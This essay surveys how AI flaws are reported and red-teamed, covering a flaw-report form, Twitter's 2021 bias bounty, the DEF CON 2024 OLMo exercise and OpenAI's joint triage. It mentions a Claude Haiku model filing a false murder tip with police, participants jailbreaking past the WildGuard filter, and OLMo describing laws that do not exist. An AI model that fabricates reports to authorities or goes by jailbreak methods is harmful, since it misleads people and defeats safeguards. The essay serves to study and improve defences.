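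Longpre and colleagues built a form that accepts reports of all kinds of flaws and then sorts them. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. Such material must go to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine the later questions, and the finder can then send one report to several developers, security bodies and databases.

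They draw on a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, in refusing to narrow the definition of a flaw. Their definition is broader than Cattell and colleagues' because it includes breaches of an "implicit policy". Claude Haiku's false report to the Philadelphia police would count as a flaw even though Anthropic had no written rule against inventing murder tips.

A reporting channel this broad will attract weak reports. Cattell and colleagues concede that a report of bias may rest on a biased sample, and that a developer may reject a valid one on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check. Their panel is meant to address both problems, but it would need money, experts and access to the model. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of their form with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

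This proposal is closer to a merger than it sounds. Both kinds of report would use the same form, and the intended recipients include CERT and MITRE, the two security bodies that helped design it. Longpre and colleagues separate the reports only in how they are handled after they arrive.

### The argument for involving the public

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests a test protects, and argue that these are questions about power that better testing methods can't answer. They also object that public events let people test only what a company has already built, so the public has no say in systems still under development.

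*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that failures can begin with decisions made long before anyone writes code. It proposes testing at seven stages, from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely too much on the system.

One objection is that this is no longer testing, because a company can't reproduce, repair and close the finding that it shouldn't have built a product. Members of the public also disagree, and it is unclear who could speak for them. Yet Grok's image editor shows why early questions matter. Letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph was a design choice, and it would have been much easier to change before the editor was built than after thousands of people had used it.

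Grok is better evidence for early review than for public participation, because an employee could have asked the same question. Outsiders matter more when employees don't know about a harm, or know about it but can't stop the launch. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends that AI testers adopt methods from computer security, so its proposal could be combined with joint teams. The two works aren't fully independent, because the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance was involved in both.

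### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter tried a separate channel in 2021. A year earlier, users had noticed that its image-cropping algorithm seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and the company's own study confirmed a bias. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, it published the code and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500 for evidence of further harms. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Twitter awarded $7,000 in total.

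Contestants found biases that the company's study had not covered. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that the algorithm preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely featured people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

Scoring the entries was harder. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the Twitter engineer Kyra Yee called traditional bug bounties "pretty black-and-white", whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair. Twitter gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged research on harms to small groups such as trans people, who may suffer the worst effects. The organisers eventually added honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

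*Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop in which queer participants questioned who owns bias bounties, what incentives they create and whether they work. A company that invites the public to take part can still decide which harms count most if it writes the scoring rules.

Twitter kept its algorithmic bias contest separate from its security bounty. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), staff would close any bias report sent to the security programme as "Not Applicable", and the information security department didn't run the contest. But Twitter's head of security, Peiter Zatko, was one of the four judges, so Twitter separated the reporting channels more than the people.

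The contest doesn't show whether a bias report would lead a company to repair a product. Twitter wrote in *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) that it had begun reducing its use of automatic cropping in May 2021, two months before the contest opened. The contest was also held only once, although its organiser, Rumman Chowdhury, hoped to make it permanent.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

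AI Village, a group founded by Sven Cattell, tested his own flaw-disclosure proposal at DEF CON in August 2024. The group's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* describes the exercise as a modified version of the security field's process for cataloguing vulnerabilities, and says the organisers wanted to see where it would break down.

The target was OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, with a filter called WildGuard. Its model card made deliberately unachievable claims, such as that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Participants had to show with data that one of the claims was false. Staff from the Allen Institute and a partner organisation acted as the vendor and judged the reports, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to independent experts.

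According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a report earned a bounty if it led the vendor to change the model's documentation, even if nobody repaired the model.

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) say in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and wrote 200 reports, and that the organisers paid $7,400 of a possible $10,000. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the total paid at $7,850, which went to 48 people, about one participant in ten.

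Many participants judged success as a security tester would. They found a prompt that got past the filter and submitted it, as they would report a flaw in a website. The judges returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the reports gave one example of a known weakness and no evidence that the model failed systematically. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day.

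One security engineer was angry when his single examples were rejected, and again when the rule changed. After several talks with the judges, he produced broader evidence and earned $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. Hackers can evidently learn to report rates rather than single examples, but he had judges on hand to explain what they wanted. An online form would offer much less help.

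Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls realising that he should attack the model card instead of the model. The card didn't indicate whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, so he asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation". OLMo described the bill and gave it a number. He submitted eight such prompts and wrote 12 more when the judges asked for 20. The vendor then added a warning about professional advice to the card.

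Numbers alone couldn't settle what deserved a warning. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the card should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a tester would need this many prompts to distinguish 90% from 95%:

n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² / 0.05² ≈ 185

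That would establish the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether it matters.

A report that lists only a model's failures can also mislead. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions, as claimed, a tester who sends 400 will still get about 20 bad replies, enough to fill a report without disproving the claim. The exercise guarded against this by logging every prompt and reply, and spot checks found several reports that didn't match their own data. A company that receives reports from strangers would need similar logs.

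The exercise also produced some evidence for joint teams. While processing reports, the vendor discovered that the way it had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo made jailbreaks easier. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal automatically. Participants couldn't see how the parts fitted together, so some were unknowingly reporting a fault in the software around the model.

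### Joint triage at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both sort the reports sent to the Safety Bug Bounty, and can move them to the security programme. Someone who chooses the wrong programme therefore doesn't have to start again, whereas at Twitter they would have had to.

This arrangement combines how the two programmes receive reports but doesn't change their definitions. An ordinary jailbreak falls outside both programmes, so both teams may review it and reject it. OpenAI announced the arrangement on the programme's opening day, so the announcement includes no results. To judge the arrangement, outsiders would need to know how many reports the teams pass to each other, how many both reject, and what the rejected reports describe. If most of the rejected reports concern the same few harms, OpenAI would know what its definitions leave out.

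### Can a policy violation be verified?

Yee's contrast between security and bias is partly right. A second tester can check whether and how often a model produces some text, but must judge whether the text breaks a policy. At DEF CON, that judgement sometimes depended on why the user was asking or on the country, since a religious image that is illegal in one country may be celebrated in another.

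The judges could consult legal experts and look up whether a chemical was dangerous, but they couldn't reliably grade replies in Japanese or Korean. On the second day, the organisers therefore accepted only reports in English. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if a company can't judge reports about some use of its model, it should consider forbidding that use. A company that applied this strictly would have to forbid medical questions unless it had access to medical expertise.

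Security has its own disputes, and AI Village points to those over individual vulnerabilities between the National Vulnerability Database and the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. These disputes tend to be about whether a flaw matters, and seldom about how the software behaves. Everyone reporting through a shared channel could therefore give the same information about what happened and how often, and people who know the subject could judge the harm.

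### Who decides the scope?

The proposals differ more on this question than on methods, and so do the three trials.

| Proposal or trial | Who sets the scope | How an outsider can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint teams (Sinha and colleagues) | The system's owner and the red team | Persuade one of them |
| Flaw disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | The developer, in its documentation | Show that an unlisted use is common |
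| Public participation (Singh and colleagues) | The public has a share in the decision | Take part before the system is finished |
| Twitter, 2021 | Twitter's ethics team, advised by lawyers and judges | Impress the judges enough for an honourable mention |
| DEF CON, 2024 | The model card and the judges | Get the card changed, or appeal |
| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Ask for a case-by-case exception |

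If testers rely on the developer's documentation to define flaws, the developer can remove a flaw by editing the document. In OLMo's card, the developer promised to support all common uses, which gave participants plenty to attack. A more cautious company could list a few approved uses and treat everything else as the user's responsibility. If it left out emotional support, a report that its chatbot had encouraged self-harm might be out of scope, even if many people used the chatbot for emotional support. Cattell and colleagues anticipate this and would bring common but unforeseen uses into scope, though the company may dispute which uses are common. OpenAI has already described a teenager's conversations about suicide as "unforeseeable use" in court.

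Participation would give outsiders more influence only if companies also let them discuss their findings publicly. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (Smith, 2022) summarises an Algorithmic Justice League report that calls for protecting outside researchers and guaranteeing some public disclosure. OpenAI's private biology bounties have confidentiality agreements and offer no such guarantee. This secrecy is easy to defend for weapons advice but would be harder to justify for a finding about bias.

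### When there is no complete fix

Security procedures are designed for findings that end in a repair, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the field already has exceptions. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers block known attacks and add layers of protection that make new ones harder to carry out.

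They recommend treating prompt injection and similar weaknesses the same way, with the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. Under this scheme, Microsoft could close EchoLeak in May 2025 while its class stayed open, and the three ReLeak attacks of 2026 would count as new vulnerabilities.

Merging the two would still have drawbacks. A long list of closed findings is normally a sign that a product is getting safer, but here it might only mean that attackers keep finding new wording. Disclosure also becomes harder to time, because publishing an attack that nobody can fully fix gives criminals a guide, while keeping it secret leaves users uninformed. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays before publication, which favours secrecy. If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders usually can't see which version they are using. Cattell and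 colleagues note that outsiders also can't reproduce the original problem after a repair.

The remedy at DEF CON was a change to the documentation. McGregor and colleagues think the new warning about legal advice makes harm less likely among responsible users. It may well help a company that reads the model card before building a product on OLMo, but someone who asks that product about an eviction notice will probably never see it.

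Cattell writes in the almanack that AI security should aim to make any break "expensive and short lived". This makes sense against attackers, who may give up or move to an easier target. But making attacks harder doesn't help a distressed teenager, so for such cases a company would have to keep the finding open and keep measuring how often the model fails.
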